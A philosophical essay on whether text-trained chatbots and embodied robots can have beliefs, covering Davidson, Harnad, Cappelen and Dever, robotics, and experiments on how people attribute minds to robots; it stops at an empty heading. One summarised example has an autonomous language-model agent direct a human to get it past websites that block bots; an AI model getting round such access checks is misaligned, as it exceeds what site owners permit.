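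Davidson concluded that a person's responses, taken alone, don't determine which of their causes her thought is about. Suppose that Ana says "table" whenever there is a table in front of her. She seems to be thinking about the table, but it causes her to speak only through other causes. Each time, light from the table forms a pattern on her retinas and sets off signals in her optic nerves. If we know only that something regularly makes her say "table", we have as much reason to think that her word is about the retinal patterns as about the table. Saying that she responds to similar things in the same way doesn't settle the question, because the retinal patterns are similar to each other too, at least in that they all make her say "table".

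Now Ben sits down opposite Ana. He sees the table from the other side, so the pattern on his retinas is different from hers. He also says "table", and each of them notices what the other says. We can draw one line from Ana back through the causes of her response, another from Ben back through the causes of his, and a third between the two of them. Each person's retinas lie only on that person's causal line. The first two lines meet at the table, and Davidson takes the table to be what both of them are thinking about.

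Ben also makes it possible for Ana to be wrong. Suppose she says "table" and Ben, from his side, can see that the object is a painted board. Their responses then differ, and Ana can learn that how things look to her isn't always how they are. Davidson held that a creature without this idea of error has no beliefs, and that it can get the idea only by communicating in language with someone else. Two dogs that watch the same cat and each other form a triangle, but he didn't think that was enough for thought.

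The triangle has some well-known difficulties, including how to pick out which shared cause a thought is about. Ana's and Ben's responses to the table have other causes in common, such as the lamp that lights it and the carpenter who built it. Davidson can say that the relevant cause is the nearest one they share, but this fails when two astronomers look at the same photograph of a galaxy. The nearest cause they share is the photograph, yet they are thinking about the galaxy. Their later remarks would make this clear only to someone who could already tell what their words were about, which is what the triangle was supposed to explain.

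Ana probably doesn't need Ben, either. She could walk round the table, or touch it as well as look at it, which would give her several lines of her own that cross there. She could put a cup down on the painted board and watch it fall. Davidson would reply that, without someone to disagree with, she would be startled but wouldn't have the idea of a mistake. That is hard to believe of anyone who goes back and checks the board before trying again. If a lone creature can do all this, Davidson's problem gives it a reason to move around and use more than one sense, but no particular reason to have company.

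If the argument does work, it still doesn't obviously require bodies. It requires two creatures to respond to the same thing by different routes, and to respond to each other's responses. People do this with eyes and voices, but a person and a program can do something similar with a spreadsheet. She enters a total, the program flags it as inconsistent with the figures above it, and she looks again and corrects it. Both are responding to the same spreadsheet, and they can disagree about it.

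When Ben tells a text-only chatbot that his table has a wobbly leg, he is responding to the table, but the chatbot is responding to what he typed. The causal line from the table to the chatbot passes through Ben, so if he is wrong about the leg, the chatbot has no other way to find out. Ben's line and the chatbot's first cross at the sentence. On Davidson's argument, the chatbot therefore has no thoughts about the table, though it might have thoughts about the sentence. If Ben points a phone camera at the table and the system can use the picture, it gets its own line to the table without having a body.

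Davidson also requires the system to have shared a world with someone, but not necessarily with us. If Ana learned "table" from Ben, a stranger who has met neither of them can still say what Ana believes about tables. So even his argument, the only one here that requires another person, supports a weaker claim than Premise 2.

### Cities known only from books

A woman in Leeds who has never left England can believe that Samarkand is hot in July. Nobody she knows has seen the city either, but her belief is about Samarkand, and the weather there could prove her wrong. Philosophers usually explain this by saying that she inherits the name's reference from the people who used it before her. Somebody in contact with the city named it, others picked up the name from them, and the chain eventually reached her. Such theories are called externalist because they hold that facts outside a person's head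 help determine what her words and thoughts are about.

Cappelen and Dever point out that they have never visited the Tianzi mountains in China but can still discuss them, ask about them and put them in a book. They think the same sort of causal chain connects ChatGPT to things, because it was trained on text containing countless expressions that people used to refer to them. On this view, lacking a body doesn't prevent ChatGPT from thinking about things, just as Plato's death doesn't prevent us from thinking about him.

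A defender of Harnad will say that the woman in Leeds can draw on her own experience. She has been in other cities and on hot days, and she uses that experience to understand "Samarkand", roughly as Harnad's learner uses experience of horses and stripes to understand "zebra". The text-trained system has no such experience to begin with. This seems to me the hardest objection to inherited reference, because all the familiar examples involve people who already have a lot of experience when they learn a new name.

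Kripke's own account raises a further difficulty, because he thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. If that is right, a system needs at least one intention before it can inherit any reference, and whether text-trained systems have intentions is part of the dispute. An externalist can drop the requirement or replace it with something that training could provide, such as a tendency to use a name as the people it came from use it. Cappelen and Dever explored such modified theories in an earlier book.

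Cappelen and Dever no longer rest their case on theories of how people talk about things. They argue that we are far more certain that people can talk about Paris than we are of any such theory. They think the same goes for ChatGPT. It told them that Paris is the capital of France, so it can talk about Paris, and philosophers should now work out how. But while nobody disputes that people can talk about Paris, Bender and Koller dispute that ChatGPT can. Cappelen and Dever reply that hundreds of millions of users treat ChatGPT as understanding them, and that this outweighs a few theorists' reactions to the octopus thought experiment. It may well outweigh those reactions, but it is evidence about what people attribute to ChatGPT, and sincere users can be wrong.

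### Marbles in a bag

Cappelen and Dever also respond to the embodiment objection as Shanahan states it. They quickly set aside the idea that ChatGPT is literally outside our world, since it runs on physical machines and there is only one world. They don't think Shanahan means that anyway.

On a more serious reading, the complaint is that a chatbot can't update its beliefs in light of evidence from the world. Cappelen and Dever answer that many people are dogmatic or biased and update badly, yet they still have beliefs. They also give an example of ChatGPT updating. A user says he has picked a marble at random from a bag of 999 large red marbles and one small blue one. ChatGPT is 99.9% confident that the marble is red. When the user adds that it is small, ChatGPT's confidence drops to 0%.

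The point about dogmatic people doesn't answer Shanahan, because he asks for the ability to revise beliefs by observing the world, and even very stubborn people have it. A man who ignores every argument about politics still notices when the pot is empty. The marble example is better evidence, because ChatGPT does change its answer for a good reason. But the exchange would go the same way if there were no bag. It shows that ChatGPT can revise an answer when a user tells it something new, while Shanahan was worried about what happens when the user doesn't tell it.

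Cappelen and Dever expect the objection that ChatGPT is only getting more text, which leads to their other reading, on which a chatbot lacks any causal connection to the world. They answer that being told things is a way of encountering facts. If Josh really has the bag, then telling ChatGPT about it connects ChatGPT to facts about Josh's marbles. This connection runs through text, but we don't usually say that people are cut off from marbles because their connection runs through their eyes and ears.

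Josh might be lying, and a chatbot that has only testimony can't look in the bag. Cappelen and Dever reply that it can check one piece of testimony against another. Someone could still distrust all testimony, but she could distrust all her senses too. This reply is fair if the question is whether the system has beliefs at all. If a prisoner learned about the outside world only from letters and was thoroughly deceived, we would still say that he had beliefs, though false ones. In a single conversation, however, the testimony about Josh's bag usually comes from Josh alone, so the chatbot has nothing to check it against. The comparison with the prisoner is also limited because he, like the woman in Leeds, already knows what marbles are.

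### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) try to keep Harnad's demand for grounding without requiring a body. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and grounding as giving symbols consistent, causal values based on things in a reality outside the symbols. That reality can be digital.

They count an agent as intelligent if it has four properties, which they draw from five published definitions of intelligence, and they argue that none of the four requires a body:

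- Prediction doesn't even need grounding, since language models predict text extremely well from its statistics.
- Motivation does, because an agent has to rank some states of its surroundings as better than others, and symbols alone don't supply a ranking.
- Understanding causes takes interaction with an environment that has consistent rules, so that the agent can learn which changes its own actions bring about.
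- Learning from experience takes a way of scoring results and a way of improving them, and programs that mastered chess and Go had both.

The main example is a language model that runs on a server, keeps notes in files, writes its own tools and uses the internet. Its user asks it to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It looks for work it can sell, such as code fixes or data processing, and compares what each kind of work brings in. A cooperative human transfers money for it and gets it past websites that block bots, but only when the model tells them to.

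The objection that the human is the agent's body has some merit, but an executive who never leaves her desk also relies on other people to do physical work, and nobody thinks her beliefs about the business are theirs. More importantly, the agent can be wrong about what will sell, and we can see its mistakes in the bank balance, which depends on whether customers pay.

Ma and Narayanan write about intelligence, so they don't claim that their agent has beliefs or desires, and they admit that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. But an agent that ranks outcomes, learns what its actions cause and corrects itself when the money doesn't arrive has states that are answerable to something outside it, much as Premise 1 requires. If they are right, Premise 1 can be true and Premise 3 false. They concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire a feel for physical things, which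 matters much more for beliefs about pots than for beliefs about bank balances.

They leave open whether text alone can provide grounding. They report that the more common view is that it can't. For the opposing view, they cite Mollo and Millière, who argue that text-only models can achieve grounding, and Goldstein and Levinstein's work on the internal representations of language models.

### Which versions exclude a text-trained system?

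The table compares a chatbot trained only on text with a robot that has a camera and can talk, using thoughts about pots as the test case.

| Argument | What connects a thought to pots | Text-trained chatbot | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | Causal powers like a brain's | No | No, if it only runs a program |
| Harnad | Sensing pots, or the things used to describe them | No | Yes, if it can sort and name what it senses |
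| Bender and Koller | Learning from more than form | No | Not excluded |
| Davidson | Responding to pots together with another speaker | No | Possibly, if it really communicates |
| Cappelen and Dever | A causal chain, which can run through other people's words | Yes | Yes |
| Ma and Narayanan | Consistent links to something outside the symbols | Left open | Yes |

Most of these arguments exclude the chatbot, but none for the reason the situatedness argument gives. Searle excludes the robot as well. A system that had never shared anything with us could meet the conditions set by Harnad and by Bender and Koller. Davidson requires a companion, but the companion and the system could interact through a spreadsheet.

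The arguments also rule out different amounts of thought. If Harnad's dictionary argument applies to a text-trained system, it applies to every word the system has, so the system thinks neither that 17 is prime nor that the pot is full. Davidson's argument, applied one object at a time, allows thoughts about anything the system and its user can both respond to, including a proof on the screen. These limits are also easier to escape than in 2020, because developers now train many chatbots on images as well as text. A network that learns to name horses in photographs is doing at least part of what Harnad asked for and is no longer learning only from form.

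For a system that has only text, the main disagreement is between Harnad and the externalists, over whether a thinker who inherits words from others must first have grounded some words herself. Human examples can't settle this, because everyone who has learned about Samarkand from a book had already spent years seeing and touching things. We have never been able to observe someone inheriting words without that experience.

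## Does giving a machine a body place it in our world?

People who doubt that a text-trained system has beliefs often suggest connecting it to a robot, which could roll into the kitchen and look in the pot. Premise 3 is that sharing a world requires a body. It doesn't follow that a body is enough, and some of the best reasons to doubt that it is come from robotics, where researchers have built machines with bodies for decades.

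### Robots without a map

In the 1970s, a mobile robot typically used its camera to build a symbolic description of the room, then made a plan from that description and carried it out. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to think the description was the problem, because a programmer had decided what each symbol stood for and so the link between the symbol and the thing existed mainly in the programmer's head.

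From the mid-1980s, Brooks built robots that had no central description of the world. He stacked simple behaviours in layers, each running from sensors to motors. In an early robot, the lowest layer prevented collisions, the next made the robot wander, and a third made it head for distant places. The robot measured its distance from an obstacle again whenever it mattered, instead of storing the obstacle's position on a map.

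Brooks's "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990) describes a later robot, Herbert, which wandered around the laboratory's offices and picked up drink cans. A laser helped Herbert find a can and line up with it, but the arm received no signal that a can was there. The arm began to move when the wheels stopped, and the hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers.

Herbert had no symbol for cans that an outsider had to interpret, and its movements depended on real cans. Ziemke (2023) notes that people commonly think such robots overcome both Harnad's grounding problem and Searle's complaint that programs lack intentionality, because they have the physical and sensory connections that older AI seemed to lack.

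Herbert could also take a can from someone's hand, but its fingers would have closed in the same way around a can on a desk. Nothing in Herbert distinguished a can that someone was offering from one that someone had left behind. To an onlooker, it must have looked as if Herbert had accepted something, but only the person was taking part in an act of giving, even though both were in the same office handling the same can.

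Brooks himself wondered, in remarks quoted in an Electronic Book Review essay, whether every approach to building intelligent systems was completely off-base, since all living things behave in a lifelike way and robots never do. In *Machinery, Intelligence and Our Intentionality*, Schmidt (2006) claimed that attaching a robot body to a computer merely extends the artificial brain and is a poor way to build a machine with a mind of its own.

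### One lawn, two worlds

Tom Ziemke allows that robots might have some form of artificial intentionality, since robot lawnmowers and self-driving cars more or less reliably avoid obstacles and approach charging stations. But he objects to inferring from this that they share our world, because two agents can be in the same physical environment without being in the same perceptual and social world.

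Part of this idea comes from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used the German word *Umwelt* for an animal's surroundings as the animal can sense and act on them. A tick waiting on a branch responds to warmth and the smell of a mammal's skin, and to almost nothing else in the wood. The paper *turning away from an anthropocentric view on robotics* applies the idea to machines, and points out that a mosquito lives under the same sun as we do but doesn't experience it as we do. Ziemke (2002) had earlier asked, in *On the epigenesis of meaning in robots and organisms*, whether a humanoid robot could develop an *Umwelt* like ours if it learned from people and things as an infant does.

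A robot lawnmower can move around in our world and still detect very little of what we see in it. A basic model stays inside a buried wire, turns round when it bumps into something and drives to its charger when the battery runs low. Its owner sees a lawn with a patch of daisies that she'd like to keep, while the mower's sensors register the wire, the bumps and the battery level. If she unrolled a carpet inside the wire, the mower would try to mow it. *Does a Robot Lawnmower Know Anything About Grass?*, a University of Oslo thesis prompted by its author's wonder at finding such a machine's actions meaningful, describes the mower's knowledge of grass as profoundly limited.

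The social gap is easier to see on a road. A pedestrian at a crossing catches a driver's eye, and the driver nods her across. A self-driving car may detect the pedestrian, measure her speed and stop in time. But if she waves the car on because she's waiting for a friend, it may register only a person standing at the kerb and miss that she is telling it to go.

Ziemke also holds that the intentionality of artificial bodies is fundamentally different from that of natural ones. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) goes further and defends the thesis that only living creatures literally have psychological states, so no robot could have them, however sophisticated. The crossing example doesn't depend on that thesis. Even someone who thinks the car literally believes there is a person at the kerb has to admit that it lacks the belief a human driver would have formed.

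### Suspending disbelief, and belief

Ziemke concludes that people who deal with robots have to do two conflicting things. First, they need what he calls a "suspension of disbelief", a term usually applied to theatre audiences. A pedestrian can't work out a self-driving car's next move from its circuits, so she treats it as an agent that has noticed her and intends to stop.

She also needs a "suspension of belief". If a human driver has noticed her, she can assume much more about him, such as that he can tell she is elderly and understands her wave. She has to credit the car with noticing her without also assuming these other things, which is hard because in everyday life we make these attributions together.

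The first half of this resembles a theory by the psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer. They argue that people interpret social robots as depictions of characters, much like puppets or ventriloquists' dummies (Stanford News, 2023). The theory is controversial, and the journal that published it also printed responses from dozens of researchers. The theory explains how sensible people can chat to a machine. But when a puppet turns towards a noise, the puppeteer has made sure the audience's interpretation works. Nobody does this for the pedestrian, and she can get hurt if she is wrong about what the car has detected.

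*Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* (Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot survey of 66 Swedish speakers. Asked about today's robots, 47 said that robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions, 16 said they didn't know and only 3 said that robots have them. People were more open about robots in principle, with 12 saying that robots could have them and 20 saying they didn't know. This was a small convenience sample, but the lopsided result for today's robots supports the claim that most people don't think robots have minds. It might therefore seem that most people already suspend belief.

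But this general doubt doesn't help the pedestrian much. She may be sure that the car has no mind and still assume it has registered her wave. To suspend belief usefully, she has to know which attributions to drop, which requires knowing something about the car. Ziemke thinks robotics has dealt with all this only superficially. He wants researchers to study how artificial and biological bodies differ and what the differences mean when people and machines interact.

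### Eyes at the top, laser at the bottom

In *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, Thellman and Ziemke (2021) describe how people often can't tell what a robot knows or believes about the things around it, because they don't understand its sensors. This makes it hard for them to talk to the robot about objects or judge how it will respond to events.

Imagine a delivery robot in a hospital corridor. It has a head with two large eyes that look like camera lenses, but they are only decoration. The robot navigates by a laser scanner in its base, which sweeps a flat beam around at shin height and measures how long the light takes to come back. A nurse who goes by the eyes will make a series of mistakes:

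| Situation | What the eyes suggest | What the laser detects |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse waves at the robot's face | It has seen her wave | Two legs |
| The lights go out | It can't see anything | The corridor, as before |
| Someone comes up beside the robot | It hasn't noticed her | Her legs, if the beam covers that side |
| A tray sticks out from a trolley | It can see the tray | Only the trolley's wheels |
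| A clean glass door is shut | It can see the door | Often just the wall beyond |

The nurse expects too much of the robot in some cases and too little in others, so she can't correct her mistakes just by expecting less of it. She also can't avoid them by giving up talk of belief. "It believes the way is clear" is a good description of the robot in front of the glass door, and it predicts the crash, but she has to know about the laser to come up with it. Dennett's chess player didn't have this difficulty, because the rules of chess fix what information the computer has about the board.

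The builder of the robot has an advantage over the nurse, who can only watch behavior and infer the mechanism behind it. Dennett, writing about autonomous robots, cites the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's "law of uphill analysis and downhill synthesis". Roughly, it is much easier to build a mechanism and see what it does than to infer a mechanism from behavior.

The corridor example also raises a problem for the evidential reading of the situatedness argument. Seeing someone's body helps us judge what she believes, partly because human bodies are so alike. If her eyes are open and point at the door, she has almost certainly seen it. But a designer can put eyes on a robot just because customers like them, so where those eyes point need not be evidence of what the robot has seen.

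### Four experiments with a curtain

Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, tested how well people keep track of what a robot perceives, using the false-belief task they had proposed the year before. Their 155 participants watched videos of Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, sitting behind two containers with a ball in one of them. An experimenter drew a curtain in front of the robot, moved the ball to the other container and then asked the robot where the ball was. The robot answered by pointing. An eye-tracker recorded which of the robot's arms the participant glanced at just before the robot moved, and the researchers took this glance as a prediction of where it would point.

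The first experiment concerned vision. Thirty participants saw an opaque curtain, and 11 of the 13 who made a usable glance looked towards the ball's old location, as if the robot couldn't have seen the move. Another thirty saw a transparent curtain. Of the 10 usable glances, 4 went to the old location and 6 to the new one, which is no better than guessing.

Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people assume a robot perceives much as they do, and so would wrongly predict the behavior of one that could see through cloth. Their evidence is weak. Ordinary cameras can't see through a blackout curtain either, so the group with that curtain might have been thinking of the robot, Pepper, as a machine. The transparent curtain was the better test, and participants in that group showed no clear expectation that Pepper would see what a person would. Ten glances are also too few to detect anything but a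 very large effect.

In the second experiment, 30 new participants saw the opaque curtain again, but the containers now made distinctive sounds, so a person behind the curtain could have worked out where the ball had gone. The paper reports that all 8 usable glances went to the left arm, and explains that a glance to the left means the participant thinks the robot could not hear the move. It then concludes that the participants thought the robot could hear it. One of these statements must be a mistake. Until someone settles which, the experiment can't support the further claim that people's human-centred assumptions are strong.

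The third experiment tested whether people learn by watching. Participants from the first experiment now saw the robot defy expectations. It kept pointing to the right container when the curtain was opaque and to the wrong one when it was transparent. Over five trials, the share of correct predictions was 26%, 64%, 73%, 75% and 69%, so most of the improvement came after a single observation. But participants could have improved without thinking about the robot's eyesight, by learning the rule that this robot points to wherever the ball is (or was). For Dennett, a rule that predicts this well might be as good as a belief, but the rule would fail as soon as someone changed the set-up, for example by putting the robot on the other side of the curtain.

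In the fourth experiment, the researchers told 32 people beforehand what the robot could or couldn't perceive, and told another 33 nothing. Both groups then watched an opaque, a transparent and a noisy trial. The informed group made 24 correct predictions out of 38, and the other group 16 out of 36. A difference that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten. Taken alone, the opaque trial showed a clear benefit, so people did seem to understand that the robot could see through a curtain. Thellman and Ziemke say only that verbal information may not help much, and the results support little more than that.

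On average, only 38% of participants made a usable glance in any given trial. All of them watched one kind of robot on video and could not interact with it. Thellman and Ziemke expect the results to carry over to real encounters, because earlier research found that people reason about beliefs similarly whether the agent is a doll, a picture or a person in the room. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) gives some reason for caution. It reports that in virtual settings, a robot's behavior and the researchers' description of it affected how much mind people perceived in it, but the effect disappeared with a real robot.

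### Does the robot know that someone is tricking it?

All these experiments concern first-order beliefs, which are about things such as balls. A second-order belief is a belief about someone's mental state, such as the belief that the woman with the cups is trying to trick me. People who share a social world constantly depend on second-order beliefs. The friend who looks in the pot knows that the other person wants an answer.

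In *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024) showed 155 online participants a video of a humanoid robot keeping track of a ball under one of two cups. A person in the video deliberately distracted the robot and moved the ball. Nineteen per cent of participants predicted that the robot would still find it. The researchers took this as a sign that these participants implicitly credited the robot with understanding what the person was trying to do.

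The participants then played a game against a virtual version of the robot. Thellman and de Graaf's *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* appears to describe the same experiment and gives more detail about the game, in which the robot offered to divide resources. People who had credited the robot with seeing through the trick were less willing to accept unfair offers.

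People's ratings of the robot didn't match their predictions or how they played. Those who predicted that it would find the ball didn't rate its ability to reason about other minds any higher than others did. Seeing the robot find the ball raised the ratings but didn't change how people played. Relying on only one of these measures would give a misleading picture of what participants attributed to the robot.

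The 19% may not have been thinking about trickery. Someone who thought the robot had heard the cups slide, or had a second camera, would also expect it to find the ball. That would be a first-order belief, and another instance of the perceptual belief problem. The unfair offers fit the researchers' interpretation a little better, though people might also bargain harder with a robot that they thought merely had sharp senses.

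Sam Thellman and Maartje de Graaf argue that robots act mainly on first-order beliefs and desires and have no working "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others think and want. If so, people who credited the robot with seeing through the trick overestimated it. This may change, as Vinanzi, Rossi and colleagues, for example, are investigating robots that take people's mental states into account.

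### Sharing a kitchen

Someone might object that different senses can't be what keeps a robot out of our world. A woman blind from birth and her sighted brother perceive a kitchen very differently, yet nobody doubts that they share it. Davidson's triangle also allows for this, since it only requires two creatures to respond to the same thing, and a robot with a laser and a person with eyes can both detect the same table.

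The objection is right about the senses, but the siblings understand each other in ways that the nurse and the robot don't. The brother knows that his sister can't see the steam, so he tells her the pan is hot. She smells the toast burning before he does and says so. Each has a fairly good idea of what the other can perceive, they correct each other, and both know what people do in kitchens. The nurse doesn't know what the robot detects, and the robot has no information about what she sees or why she is waving.

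Some of this can change. The third experiment suggests that people can adjust to an unfamiliar machine quite quickly, at least on a simple task. Designers can help by making a robot's limits visible, as with the "white-cane" solutions that Thellman and Ziemke mention, presumably named after the cane that signals to passers-by that its user may not see them. Getting the robot to adjust to us is harder. Zebrowski and McGraw (2022), in *Carving Up Participation*, favour allowing for degrees in how artificial systems take part in social life, which seems more realistic than a single test. A robot that registered that someone was handing it a can would share more of our world than Herbert did, but still much less than the siblings share with each other.

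The lawnmower and the hospital robot show that a system can have a body and share very little of our world. A defender of the situatedness argument can accept this and still hold Premise 3, that a system can't share a world without a body. But she can no longer expect a language model to qualify for beliefs and intentions as soon as someone connects it to a robot. She has to ask what the robot can detect, whether it can take part in what people around it are doing, and whether those people can tell. If those are the conditions that matter, she also has to explain why a system without a body couldn't meet them.

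## Do people attribute more mind to a machine that is physically present?

A robot's body may have a large effect on the people who meet it even if it does little to bring the robot into our world. If people freely attributed beliefs and goals to a robot in front of them but hesitated when they saw the same robot on a screen, defenders of the situatedness argument could say that everyday practice already follows their rule. This would only be evidence about what people attribute, and people could be wrong, but it would help explain why the rule seems natural.

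People don't need a body in front of them to start talking about intentions. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film in which two triangles and a circle move around near a box with a door. When asked what had happened, all but one told a story about living beings, usually people, chasing and fighting each other. The shapes had no faces and shared no surroundings with the audience, so motion alone can be enough. This leaves open whether a body, or a body in the same room, adds anything.

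### Ellis in the kitchen

Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, compared how people explain the behaviour of a robot and of a person. They gave 90 Swedish-speaking students a questionnaire in which each page had a photograph and a sentence about a character called Ellis. Ellis was a woman for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. In six of the sentences, Ellis mops the floor, makes a fantastic cake, burns a cake, breaks a glass, gets a tip from the dinner guests or lies about having cooked the dinner. In the other two, Ellis is happy to be in the kitchen or frustrated over cooking.

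The students rated how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated how plausible seven kinds of cause were for each behaviour, including a conscious goal, an uncontrollable event and a personality trait.

On average, the students rated the robot's behaviour about as intentional as the woman's (4.16 against 4.14). They thought the robot had somewhat less control over what it did (4.08 against 4.61), and the gap was widest for lying and for being happy. The paper also counts 46 of 58 ratings of causes as similar, although eight behaviours and seven causes make only 56 combinations. Nine of the twelve clear differences concerned goals or personality. In five of the eight cases, the students found personality a better explanation for the woman's behaviour than for the robot's, perhaps because they were reluctant to say that a robot had a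 personality.

The paper's results section reports that students rated three of the four negative behaviours as less intentional when the robot did them, but its discussion section reports the opposite. The averages support the discussion. The positive behaviours averaged 5.40 for the woman and 5.00 for the robot, so the negative ones must have averaged about 2.9 for the woman and 3.3 for the robot to produce the overall averages. Students seem to have seen negative behaviours, such as burning a cake, as slightly more intentional when the robot did them, though the difference across all four was small enough to be due to chance.

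Thellman and colleagues also report that students agreed closely about the robot, with a score of 0.97 out of 1 for intentionality, and infer that the students were confident in their interpretations. But this score measures how stable the group's average is, and the average of more than forty people can be stable even when individuals disagree a lot. Converted into agreement between individual students, the 0.97 becomes about 0.4, and the group score of 0.88 for how much control the robot had becomes about 0.15.

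A bigger problem is that the sentences already described the robot in mental terms. A student who would never have said that a robot was frustrated still had to rate how intentional its frustration was. The similar ratings show that people can apply the same scheme of goals and causes to a robot once someone has described it in those terms, but not that they would have chosen those terms themselves.

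### A choice between two explanations

For *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues made 34 short picture stories, each with three photographs of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Under each story was a slider with a sentence at either end. One sentence explained what iCub did by a mental state, such as curiosity or a desire, and the other by a mechanical cause, such as a malfunction or the calibration of its motors. The 106 Italian participants moved the slider towards the explanation they found more plausible, on a scale from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental).

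The average was 40.73, slightly on the mechanical side. Marchesi and colleagues stress that this is well above 0, but that shows very little, since moving every slider at random would give an average of about 50. More informatively, people tended to push the slider towards one end or the other instead of leaving it near the middle. Of the 89 participants who had no experience with robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations overall and 27 towards mental ones.

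A score near 0 doesn't mean that someone denied iCub any mental states, because the slider only lets people move towards one explanation by moving away from the other. Dennett's chess player can give both, saying that the computer wants to protect its queen and that it is running a program. There is also no human score for comparison. Marchesi and colleagues tried the questionnaire with a person in the photographs, but participants found it very strange to explain a human's behaviour by calibration.

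Scores ranged from 10 for the most mechanical story to 78 for the most "mental", although every story had the same robot with the same facial expression. Stories that included other people seem to have scored higher. The 13 with at least one other person average about 50, the other 21 average about 35, and the six highest scores all belong to stories in which iCub is with one person. Marchesi and colleagues reported no difference between social scenes and those with iCub alone, but they were testing whether answers to the social scenes rose and fell together, not whether those scenes scored higher.

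Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) later found the same pattern more directly in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*. They gave the stories to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 that worked best as a measure. These fell into two groups, with an average score of 50.78 when iCub was interacting with a human and 30.62 when it was alone. Each story had its own pair of sentences, so some of the gap could come from the wording. If the gap is real, iCub's body can't explain it, because the body was the same in both groups. The groups differed in whether the robot seemed to be involved with someone, which is closer to the social side of situatedness than to embodiment.

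Spatola and colleagues also tested the idea that people fall back on mental explanations to save effort. They expected people who enjoy hard thinking to prefer mechanical explanations of a robot. They found a weak correlation in the opposite direction, with those people giving more mental explanations, although they present this as support for their hypothesis. These results therefore give little reason to think that people talk about a robot's beliefs and desires to save effort.

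Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022) reviewed 155 empirical studies in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*. They found that people tend to attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans. Socially interactive behaviour appears to affect the strength of this pattern. They also found conflicts between people's questionnaire answers and what researchers infer from their behaviour or brain activity.

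A robot usually differs from a desktop computer in many ways besides having a body. It often has a face and a name, it moves, and its designers may have built it to seem friendly. If people attribute more mind to robots than to computers, that seems to support the view that bodies matter, but these other differences could also explain it. To find out what the body contributes, researchers have to keep the other features the same.

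### In the room or on a screen

The best way to test whether people attribute more mind to a machine that is physically present is to put a robot in the room with some participants and show it to others on a screen. Researchers can add a third group who see an animated character on a screen instead. Comparing the first two groups tests the effect of physical presence. Comparing the two screen groups tests whether it matters that the character on the screen has a physical body somewhere else.

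*The Role of Physical Embodiment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wainer, Feil-Seifer and colleagues, 2006) used all three arrangements. A robot coached people through the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The coach was either beside the player, in another room and visible by video link, or simulated on a computer. This pilot, with only 12 people, found differences in how much they enjoyed the task and how attentive they thought the coach was. In a larger follow-up the next year, people rated the robot in the room with them as the most watchful, helpful and enjoyable.

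In *Anthropomorphic Interactions with a Robot and Robot-like Agent* (2008), Kiesler, Powers and colleagues had a humanoid robot or a similar-looking animated character interview people about their health. Some people sat in the room with the robot, while others saw it projected at life size. People were more engaged with the robot than with the animated character, described it in more human terms and admitted fewer bad habits to it.

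In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2011) asked people to help a humanoid robot move books. People greeted the robot and cooperated with it whether it was in the room or on a live video feed. But when it was in the room, they were more likely to obey its odd request to throw books in the bin, and they kept a greater distance from it.

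*The Benefit of Being Physically Present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 such experiments. Robots in the room were generally more persuasive than robots or characters on a screen, and people saw them more positively. People also tended to perform better with a robot in the room than with one on video. But they responded to a real robot on a screen much as they did to an animated character, so knowing that a machine has a body seems to make little difference when the body is not in the room.

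If that is right, it is a problem for Premise 3, at least as a description of what people do, because the robot on the video link meets all of the premise's conditions. The result fits better with the idea that people respond to something they could touch or bump into.

### Obeying a robot and crediting it with beliefs

Most of these experiments measured whether people liked the robot, trusted it, enjoyed its company or did what it asked. *AI or Human?* (Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell, 2025) similarly summarises earlier research as showing that embodiment increases engagement, empathy, trust and perceived intelligence. These findings don't directly show what people think a robot believes or wants, because a person can find a robot charming and clever without having any view about its beliefs.

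Perhaps people obeyed the robot in the room because they thought it really wanted the books thrown in the bin, whereas they took the same request on a screen to be a mistake. That would be a difference in the goals they attributed to the robot. But it is also harder to refuse someone who is standing there, so people might have obeyed more without thinking any differently about what the robot wanted. The extra distance they kept from the robot in the room is even easier to explain without a difference in attributed goals, because a robot on a screen can't hit anyone with its arm.

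The health interview comes a little closer. Someone who hides her snacking from an interviewer seems to be treating it as something that could learn about her snacking and disapprove. But she might feel embarrassed without thinking any of this, as people do when they sing in front of a portrait. The best evidence is probably that people found the puzzle coach more watchful when it was beside them. A watchful thing notices what happens, and noticing is close to forming perceptual beliefs. But we can't tell from a general rating of watchfulness whether the player thought the coach knew which disc she had just moved.

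Researchers could test the effect of physical presence directly and fairly easily by repeating Thellman and Ziemke's curtain experiments, in which everyone predicted the robot's answers from a video. This time, half of the participants would be in the room with the robot and half would watch a live feed. If physical presence affects which beliefs people attribute to the robot, the two groups should make different predictions. If it affects only how people feel about the robot, the predictions should match, though those in the room may like it more.

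Presence could also make people's attributions worse, for example if it led the nurse to trust the delivery robot's decorative eyes more. To support the evidential reading of the situatedness argument, researchers would have to show that people in the room with a robot attribute beliefs to it more accurately, not just more often.

### A board-game program and a robot puppy

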